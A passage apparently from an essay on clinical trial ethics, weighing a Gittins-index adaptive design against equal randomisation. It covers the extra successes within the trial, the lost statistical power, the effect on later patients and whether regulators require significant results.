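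The other main objection concerns patients outside the trial. In the 148-patient simulation, the Gittins index produced 11 more successes than equal randomisation but lowered the power from 81% to 36%. If doctors adopt the new treatment only after a significant result, the lower power leads to an average of about 0.09 fewer successes per later patient (0.45 × 0.2). With more than about 124 later patients, equal randomisation produces more successes overall.

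But suppose doctors use whichever treatment looked better in the trial. The Gittins index settled on the worse treatment slightly less often than an equal trial would have, so the 11 extra successes would come at no loss to later patients. The ethical case against the Gittins index in this example therefore depends on whether doctors and regulators insist on a significant result. They have good reasons to do so for new drugs, which often have unknown side effects and high prices, and whose makers have an interest in the result. The case is weaker when both treatments are already in common use and cost about the same, as when a hospital chooses between two standard operations.
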